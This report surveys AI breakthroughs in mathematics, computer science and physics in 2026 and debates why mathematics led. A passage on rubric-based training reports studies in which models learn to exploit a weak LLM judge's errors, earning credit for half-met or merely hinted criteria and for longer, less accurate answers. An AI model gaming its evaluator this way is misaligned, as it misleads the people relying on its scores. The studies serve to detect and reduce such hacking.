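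OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the day after they published. OpenAI said about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem, according to The News International's *OpenAI's Navier-Stokes math breakthrough sparks dispute over who gets credit* (2026). The BBC's headline gave the time as 88 hours. If every agent had run throughout, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a century.

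Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress the week before and then applied the same method to the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Bubeck said the model had also solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But the model's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, and Bubeck said the model developed it over the weekend, after the date when Buckmaster believes the news reached OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. An anonymous Belgian mathematician complained in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI's paper lists only "OPENAI" as its author, so readers cannot separate the contributions of its staff, its agents and earlier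 researchers.

Whatever happened in those few days, OpenAI's model was the first to prove blow-up for Navier–Stokes in a form the prize problem accepts, and the main idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba said he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock".

The Caltech team instead trained a neural network to satisfy the Euler equations approximately, steering it away from the trivial solutions that such networks tend to find. They then refined the result until they could rigorously bound its error. To complete a proof, they still had to show that a true solution stays close to the approximate one. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (Anima on AI, 2026) presents this work as evidence that blow-up occurs with no force and no boundary.

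In November Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to the unforced problems, working with Matei Coiculescu on Euler. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed that day's results in order of how well people had digested them, with Euler first. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof depends on a numerical calculation that the pair had not released when they posted the paper, so nobody else could check the whole argument yet.

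### OpenAI's release of 372 results

Before October, unusual effort, such as 10,000 agents or months of work by an expert, could explain most of the big results. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in 17 areas of mathematics and neighbouring fields. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

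The model tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, and had results to report on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the most careful breakdown. By OpenAI's own description, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but comparing such rates means little unless the lists of problems are equally hard.

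A special case can still be a major theorem. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relates the number of rational points on an elliptic curve to the behaviour of a certain function. According to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), OpenAI's model proved the conjecture's full formula for almost all members of certain families of curves, along with a conjecture from 1979. Neither result came with a formal proof, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture remains open.

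Of the 372 results, 156 (about 42%) have a complete proof in Lean. 机器之心 puts the figure at about 60%, probably because it counts any result that came with some Lean code, and not all of that code covers the main theorem. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. But these are only the mistakes found in four days, and more are likely to turn up among the results without complete Lean proofs. If we count only the results with complete Lean proofs, the model succeeded on about 4% of the problems it tried, and no earlier system or person has done anything similar on open research problems.

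Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. There were about 11 attempts for every result, so including the failed ones would make the figure nearly 11 times as high if each cost as much as a success. Even $10,000 for a research theorem is far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such work used to take.

Leech and colleagues also checked the release against a list of the 500 most important open problems and found apparent proofs of 90. Language models made the list by comparing problems two at a time, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) warns that it is not an expert consensus. But specialists had much the same impression. Wu looked at the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in his field.

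The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. In more than 160 years, mathematicians had excluded them only from a sliver at the edge that narrows higher up the strip. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Because they are symmetrical about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

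This means that the number of primes below x can differ from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the Riemann hypothesis holds. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement of its formal proof takes up only nine lines, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement. The result was also an exception to the standard low-compute procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

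Other results are harder to check because they depend on each other. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The corresponding question about fractions stayed open until OpenAI's model settled it in 62 pages. The argument relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so anyone checking it has to check their proofs too.

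Litt's doubt about creativity looks weaker after this release, but it has not entirely gone. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that he said could not be farther apart. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. Leech and colleagues, however, suggest that the zeta proof has few really new ideas, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians also do much of their work by seeing how to combine methods that nobody else had managed to combine.

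### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude moved the line from 7/8 to 1/2. Tao's title refers to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

Their proof exists mainly as Lean code, so it depended on AI having become good at formalization as well as at finding arguments. Anthropic had demonstrated this skill at formalization in September with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Voss (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*. Andrew Wiles had already completed a proof of that theorem in the 1990s, but the proof draws on a great deal of 20th-century number theory, much of which nobody had put into Lean. A system that can formalize all of this in 11 days can also check its own work on a new problem as it goes.

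Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had no written paper when he announced the Riemann proof. For most of the history of mathematics, nobody would have accepted a proof without a paper, but the Lean code let other people confirm this one within days. Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has said how much computing the proof took.

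### Counting the famous problems

Individual results, even famous ones, could give a misleading picture because companies choose what to announce. In early December, djbinder tried to measure the change more systematically by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

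Those 34 years therefore produced at most 31 solutions, or fewer than one a year. The recent rate is equivalent to 64 a year, about 70 times as high. It cannot last long on this list, since the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in a little over a year. Those problems may also be harder for AI.

Counting mentions measures fame, and problems can be famous because they are old, easy to state or useful as assumptions in other papers. It also gives a problem that AI solved alone the same weight as one that AI solved with months of expert guidance. But the method does not depend on what AI companies consider important, and a 70-fold increase is much too large to be explained by one person's choices in making a list.

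The count also suggests that AI doesn't mostly refute conjectures by finding counterexamples, as many people suspect. That would be a less impressive skill than proving general statements, because a computer can search a huge number of candidates and often needs to find only one counterexample. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372. 机器之心 found only about 50, but it searched the summaries for words such as "counterexample", which probably missed some.

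### First in which sense?

Mathematics is now clearly ahead on problems that have already been posed. AI solved a third of its best-known problems in six months, which has not happened in any other science. Mathematics was not the first science in which AI solved a famous problem, because AlphaFold had predicted protein structures well five years earlier. Part of the lead may still come from how easy mathematical results are to count.

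AI has not automated all of the work of mathematics. People posed essentially all the problems on these lists, some more than a century ago. Nicholas Williams, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. But he thought the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart was ending. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the topics in OpenAI's release, called open problems a resource that gives the community structure and long-term goals, and that it had built up over decades or centuries. AI is now using up that resource faster than anyone is adding to it.

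Choosing problems well has also become harder for people. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in the autumn suggested that, when hiring and promoting, departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Research is changing so fast that a plan may be out of date before anyone reads it. There is little evidence on whether AI chooses problems well, because so far companies have mostly tested it on questions from existing lists.

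There is much better evidence about explanation, and it is mixed. Wilton found that OpenAI's write-ups varied wildly in quality, and expected it to take months to check and digest them all. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of his own Euler result the most horrendous he had ever read. He and Alpöge understood the problem as well as anyone, but they needed weeks of hard work to turn the proof into a paper, and they were still not satisfied with it.

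But some explanations came quickly. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, located where they would badly disrupt the expected behaviour of the primes. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within a month other mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford found one that Tao called "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages, mostly because he was looking for a version with more elementary tools.

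AI also did much of this work. Green found his version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the simpler proofs, generally avoids reading AI papers. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. In these cases, people decided which result deserved a better proof and when an explanation was good enough.

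How long it takes to explain a proof seems to depend heavily on the proof itself. The Landau–Siegel argument turned out to have a short core that a good mathematician could grasp in a few weeks. Nobody knows whether the Riemann proof has one. If it does, mathematicians may understand why the hypothesis is true within months. Otherwise they may have to accept and use an important theorem without anyone understanding why it is true.

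The results have so far changed hardly anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. Leech and colleagues judge that even the theorem about the zeta function has none. It removes chance from some methods of testing whether a number is prime, but the methods that use chance are already fast. Aaronson has no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical uses if the relevant mathematicians came to understand them. Other fields therefore also have to wait for people to absorb the proofs, unless they leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas.

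## Is the lead in mathematics due to cheap checking or to general ability?

AI may be ahead in mathematics because computers can check proofs, or because models have become good at reasoning in general and mathematics needs little else. If automatic checking is the cause, fields without it should lag until someone finds a substitute. If general ability is the cause, AI should soon do comparable work in any field that consists mostly of reasoning, even without automatic checking.

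### Rival explanations

Mathematics has other advantages besides cheap checking. As Frank (2026) notes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Each possible cause of the lead predicts something different about other fields:

| Possible main cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Computers can check the answers cheaply | Software keeps pace with mathematics, and fields that rely on expert judgment or experiments lag |
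| Models have become better at reasoning in general | Other fields that consist mostly of reasoning follow soon |
| Nearly all of mathematics is written down | AI does about as well in law, philosophy and theoretical physics |
| Mathematics needs no physical data | Theory and simulation keep pace, and laboratory work lags |
| The work splits into small parts | AI does well on large projects that divide easily, and badly on problems that turn on one idea |
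| AI companies chose to work on mathematics | The order differs between companies and changes with their priorities |
| Failed attempts cost little | AI lags wherever a mistake is expensive or permanent, as in surgery |

Mathematics has all of these advantages, so we can't tell from its success which ones matter. The advantages are also connected. Companies may have worked on mathematics partly because its answers are easy to check, and they are easy to check partly because nobody has to collect physical data. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one factor at a time and from fields that have some of the advantages but not others.

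### Training on mathematics and testing other skills

One way to test for general ability is to train a model only on mathematics and see whether it gets better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

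Reinforcement learning raised the model's average mathematics score from 28% to 54%. It also raised the model's scores from 43% to 58% on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and from 30% to 41% on a programming test. The better of the two imitation models did nearly as well in mathematics, at 50%, but its average on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation fell from 46% to 21%. Whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks therefore depends a lot on how the model acquired it.

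Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other subjects by the gain in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, transfer to other reasoning tasks was about 80%, but most of that comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose sixfold from a very low starting point. Without that test, the figure would be about 15%, which is weaker evidence for general ability.

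Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics, by 18 to 26 percentage points. Mathematics training improved its science the least, adding 9 points on GPQA, compared with 27 for science problems and 19 for puzzles. A model that trained on science and then on mathematics scored 13 points lower in science than one that stopped after science.

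Even the 9 points may overstate the benefit. The model started at 11% on GPQA, where each question has four options and random guessing would score 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish its answers and present them in the right form. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same model but measured its initial score on a subset of GPQA as 43%, and training on mathematics did not change that score.

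Training on mathematics has had mixed effects on programming. The model in Yin and colleagues' experiment gained 24 points on a programming test after training on mathematics problems, almost none of which involved code. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training often made models worse at programming, though it helped with puzzles. Transfer is hard to predict for other subjects too. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that practised on games did poorly at those games but gained 22 points in algebra.

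*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for some of this. Models improved considerably at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and working with tables. Models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning may bring out what they already know. They improved much less on the hardest mathematics and programming tests than on the easy ones.

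If this is right, the transfer experiments support the explanation from written text at least as much as the one from general ability. Fields that people have written a lot about should benefit most from training on mathematics. But the experiments used small models and tested them mostly on exam questions, so they can't show whether a model that has learned to prove research theorems is better at designing experiments.

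Yin and colleagues also varied the reward, and their result counts against the view that easy checking explains the whole lead in mathematics. They trained one copy of the model on ordinary chat requests. A second model, trained on human preferences and given no correct answers, scored its replies. This copy scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, almost the same as the 79.8% of a copy trained on mathematics with an exact check. So at this level, a model can get most of the benefit without any exact checking.

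The exact check did help more on the hardest contest problems, where it led to a score of 14.3% against 11.7%. A model that scores replies can probably recognize good reasoning about a textbook problem, but this gets harder as problems approach the limit of what anyone knows. Training on mathematics helped less with open-ended conversation than training on chat did. In a comparison, the copy trained on chat won 61% of the time and the copy trained on mathematics 30%. Training only on exactly checked problems would therefore leave a model well behind at work whose quality depends on more than a correct final answer.

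### Searching METR's tasks for a cause

Another approach is to look for properties shared by the tasks on which AI does unusually well. One analyst tried this with METR's software tasks. For each task, the analyst calculated how far four models' success rates were above or below what METR's curve predicted from the time a person would need. GPT-5.4 then explored each task and rated it on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether it could undo mistakes and whether the work could be split up.

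Before seeing the full results, the analyst had named three properties as the most promising. One was a version of Greenblatt's idea that AI does best on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas. All three had small effects, and one of the effects went in the wrong direction. The only property in a wider set with a statistically significant effect was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

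The result is weak evidence against the easy-checking explanation, because every task in the set is a software task with an automatic score, so the tasks vary little in how easy they are to check. The ratings and METR's estimates of human time were also imperfect. The analyst still believed that AI is much better at some tasks than others, and guessed that the most important factors are how close a task is to what companies train on and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps. The result suggests that no single, easily measured property explains much of the variation within software.

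### Comparisons between fields and between companies

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for changes in the speed of progress on four measures. Progress had accelerated on three: an index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The acceleration seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

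The three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A smaller speed-up there would fit the explanation that AI leads in mathematics because the results are easy to check. But there are no good long-running measures of other work to show whether AI's progress there accelerated too.

The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A computer scores these tasks automatically, so easy checking alone evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that the tasks' restrictions, which companies have not trained for, may be responsible. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so it has little of the room to fail and try again that helps so much in mathematics. Epoch AI also had only about a year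 of earlier data, so it could have missed a real change.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game that the organization turned into a benchmark, even though it is very easy to check who won a game. Quick and reliable feedback helps only if the system can work out what to do differently next time.

Comparing companies helps separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of each company's priorities. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had called the model the best to date for software engineering, but it scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found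 that Anthropic's models have been relatively strong in software engineering and weak in mathematics for most of their history, although their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

Mathematics and software are both easy to check, so ease of checking can't explain why one company leads in mathematics and another in software. Differences in training data and priorities probably do, but the gaps between companies are small. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. At that pace, a three-point lead equals about two months of progress.

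These scores do not show that AI is better at mathematics than at programming. Astra's 170 means that it does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general score of 170 would. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces every subject's index to rise at the same overall pace. The indices therefore can't show which field has progressed faster.

A company's priorities may matter more when it takes on a new field. Google DeepMind chose to work on protein structure and had an early breakthrough with AlphaFold. But AlphaFold relied on existing measurements, so it doesn't show that a company's determination would be enough in a field without such data.

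The best statistical evidence for general ability is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks that test the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks that test different ones. If mathematical skill were largely separate from other skills, the second figure should be much lower. However, part of the correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, because a recent model beats an old one at almost everything. AI could also improve at everything together and still be far better at some things than others.

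Daniel Litt argued for general ability in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI. He didn't think mathematics was special. He thought the main obstacle to good research mathematics, as to automating anything else, was that models could not do tasks that take a person months. He said he would not be surprised if good mathematical research arrived once AI could handle software projects of that size. In mid-2026, AI rebuilt a program that would take an engineer weeks, within months of its first major result on the unit distance problem. That timing fits Litt's view, but it would also fit if progress in both fields depended on the work being easy to check.

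Within mathematics, Litt found models better than himself at proving inequalities but not very good at number theory or algebraic geometry. He suspected that inequalities had more training data and that writing code helped more with them. He also had the impression that experts at OpenAI had guided its models in optimization. Proofs in number theory are in principle as checkable as proofs of inequalities, so something other than checking must explain the difference.

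By November, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in number theory. In ten months, it had largely overcome a weakness in the field that seemed to come from a lack of data and attention. This is some of the best evidence that a field can catch up quickly. But number theory could use everything that had already worked elsewhere in mathematics, including Lean, so we can't infer from it how fast a field without reliable checks would catch up.

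### Grading answers against written criteria

Researchers are trying to give other fields a substitute for exact checking. A common method is to write a list of criteria, or rubric, for each question and have a language model judge whether an answer meets them. Training then rewards answers that meet more of the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this in medicine and science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a weight. In one version, the reward was

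r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a question about chest pain has one essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 (tell the patient to seek emergency care), an important one of 0.7 (ask about other symptoms) and an optional one of 0.3 (explain possible causes). An answer that meets all but the important one gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. An exact check is the special case of a single criterion.

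The version that worked best gave the judge the same criteria but let it choose one overall score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, this version did up to 31% better in relative terms than training in which the judge scored answers without criteria. On GPQA, which has definite answers, the relative improvement was 7%. The HealthBench gain may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well in both.

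The method also depends on already knowing what a good answer looks like. In another HealthBench test, models trained with criteria based on reference answers scored 36%. When the criteria came from a model that had not seen those answers, they scored 32%, about the same as models trained with a simpler method that compared each reply with a reference answer. Open research problems have no reference answers, so the method loses some of its advantage on the problems where science would most need it.

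*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, examined how models exploit such judges. The researchers trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models from different companies as a reference. They then counted the cases where a model had just learned to satisfy a criterion according to its judge, but all three reference models disagreed.

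With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, the judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria in medicine and 20% in science. Training had focused the model on the judge's mistakes. The judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the answer had only hinted at. In other cases it accepted anything on roughly the right topic.

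The stronger judge made far fewer such mistakes. The share was 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, and it did not keep rising. Even then, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers only when they were given the criteria, and otherwise preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria mostly rewarded including things, so a long answer could score higher while adding errors that no criterion covered.

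*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be a preference for long answers, or for answers that flatter the reader or include claims that they are correct. Averaging many scores removes most of the noise but none of the bias, as with repeated grading of proofs. Training can then raise the score by giving answers more of what the bias favors instead of improving their quality.

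Some partial remedies exist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder to exploit the weaknesses of any one criterion. This improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a test of research questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that combining exact checks with written criteria works better than either alone. Criteria can help even in mathematics, by penalizing bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

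General ability can also partly make up for poor checking, because a few wrongly accepted answers matter less when most answers are right. This suggests that routine work in a field without exact checks could follow mathematics fairly soon, while the field's hardest open problems take much longer. But this may be too optimistic for training, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model trained against a judge gets better at producing the bad answers that the judge accepts.

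### Whether graded feedback favours the experimental sciences

Singh, in *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics*, argues that AI is well suited to discovery in the experimental sciences but limited in mathematics, where he describes breakthroughs as rare. His reason is that an answer in the experimental sciences can be nearly right. If a model's prediction is off by 10% and a small change reduces the error to 8%, the change was probably a good one. A proof, however, is either valid or invalid, and valid proofs are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of steps.

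That description has been out of date since the famous proofs of 2026. But Singh identifies a real difficulty. Most attempts at a hard proof fail, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it. The question is how AI overcame this.

AI advanced in mathematics partly because developers found graded feedback there. They can start with easier problems, and systems such as AlphaProof Nexus can check a long proof one part at a time and rate unfinished proofs. Models had also learned from a huge amount of written mathematics, so they did not have to search through every possible sequence of steps.

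Graded feedback in the sciences can take months to arrive, and measurement error can hide a small improvement. It can also reward the wrong changes. Astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets quite well with the Earth at the centre, and they could reduce the error by adding more circles, but this brought them no closer to the right explanation.

Singh's argument works better for AlphaFold. The distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms gives a graded score, which was quick to compute because scientists had already collected the measurements. Graded feedback seems to be a large advantage when it is also quick to obtain and measures what researchers care about. Singh was also right about method: he expected progress in mathematics to depend on systems that combine free exploration with strict symbolic checking, which is roughly how AI and Lean produced the Riemann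 proof.

Theoretical physics is a useful test because it shares many of the advantages of mathematics. Its arguments are written down, nobody needs a laboratory to propose a theory, and little is lost when a calculation fails. But physical theories must ultimately be tested against nature, and for some theories no decisive experiment is within reach. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November that AI systems helped produce. These include the verified Riemann proof and proofs about complexity classes, along with a "candidate" framework for quantizing gravity and a "proposed" lattice definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics.

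We would expect this difference in wording if general ability lets AI produce ideas in many fields, but people can quickly tell which ideas are right only where checking is easy. The physics proposals may still turn out to be wrong or unimportant, in which case AI's ability in physics really does lag. Mathematicians had independent checks of the Riemann proof within days, whereas physicists may need years to find out if one of the proposals is a breakthrough.

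## How bottlenecks rank the other sciences

Finding out that an idea is wrong can take less than a day in some fields and ten years in others. Four measures help to compare fields: how long a check takes, how much it costs, how completely the available data describe the subject, and how well researchers can specify a good result in advance. On these measures, theoretical computer science is closest to mathematics and medicine is furthest from it, though most fields contain both quick and slow problems.

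### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently. Lean can check these proofs like any others, so we would expect AI to advance in this field at about the same time as in mathematics, and it did. On 23 November 2026, three days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

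The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products, with one product for each way of picking one entry from each row and each column. In the determinant, half of the products have a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and a computer adding a billion of them a second would need 77 years. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut made of additions and multiplications.

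According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps for a table with n rows grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this equals n^((log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but very slowly. It passes n³ when n is about 134 million, and n¹⁰ when n has about 300 digits. OpenAI's bound is a little weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so there is still a huge gap between it and the proven minimum.

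*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. Researchers had developed a large programme for this kind of problem based on algebraic geometry, but Fortnow points out that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

The most famous question in the field, P versus NP, was still open in early December. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have long considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for it, but Fortnow doubts that the new proof helps much, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, we can test whether such a circuit always gives zero by feeding it random numbers. If it computes a polynomial of degree 100 that is not always zero, and we pick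 each input at random from a million numbers, the chance of getting zero is at most 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the same question about circuits made of logical operations.

Fortnow concluded that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog the same week that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. Both are leading experts on the problem. A proof would be as easy to check as any other, but that doesn't help predict how hard it will be to find.

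### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists propose new theories and calculate what accepted ones predict. They can check a calculation by doing it another way, but they eventually need evidence from nature to check a new theory.

AI has become very good at calculation. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact in a case where many physicists had expected none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that another of the company's models proved the formula and that the physicists who wrote the paper verified it.

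In September, Claude broke a record for calculating how six particles scatter in an idealized theory that physicists use to test their methods. Physicists calculate this scattering as a series of corrections called loops, each much harder than the last. Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and his colleagues reached eight loops in 2023, and Claude reached nine. Yicai's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026) reports that Claude did the calculation by two methods, each costing $1,000 to $2,000. One of them ran on 96 processors for about a week. Using two methods is a strong check, because a mistake would go unnoticed only if it affected both in the same way.

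Dixon helped verify the result and was surprised by it because he had thought a direct nine-loop calculation was too hard. But he added that Claude had mainly used tools that physicists had built over many years. He would consider it a real breakthrough if an AI proposed new physical principles.

A test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues suggests that these successes are not isolated. They asked other physicists for results that had never appeared online, so that no model could have memorized them. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) writes that each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60%, and soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. Ren Pingsheng reports a later score of 49 out of 50, at under $3 a problem, in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026).

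The higher figure may partly reflect corrections to the answers. When the researchers showed Astra some of the human solutions, it marked them as wrong, and several contributors then found small mistakes in their own work. Raju does not plan a second edition, because the people who write the questions now limit how hard the test can be.

The "candidate" theory of quantum gravity from November is by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also thanks his "OpenAI colleagues". He developed several of its calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

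Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity. When they apply the usual methods to Einstein's theory, adding one loop after another, the corrections become infinite. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, solves some of Einstein's equations on the surfaces that light rays trace through spacetime before making the theory quantum. He argues that certain quantities are finite if they are not split into loops, and he recovers a correction to the entropy of black holes that another physicist had found by a different method. He says one step is not yet fully rigorous, and he leaves for later what he calls "an important test", calculating how two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, scatter off each other.

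Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, thinks the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity. He asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to theories of this type and check how the paper deals with each (*Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim, 2026). They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of the agents' work, but he knows the obstacles well enough to be confident that the paper does not establish its claims.

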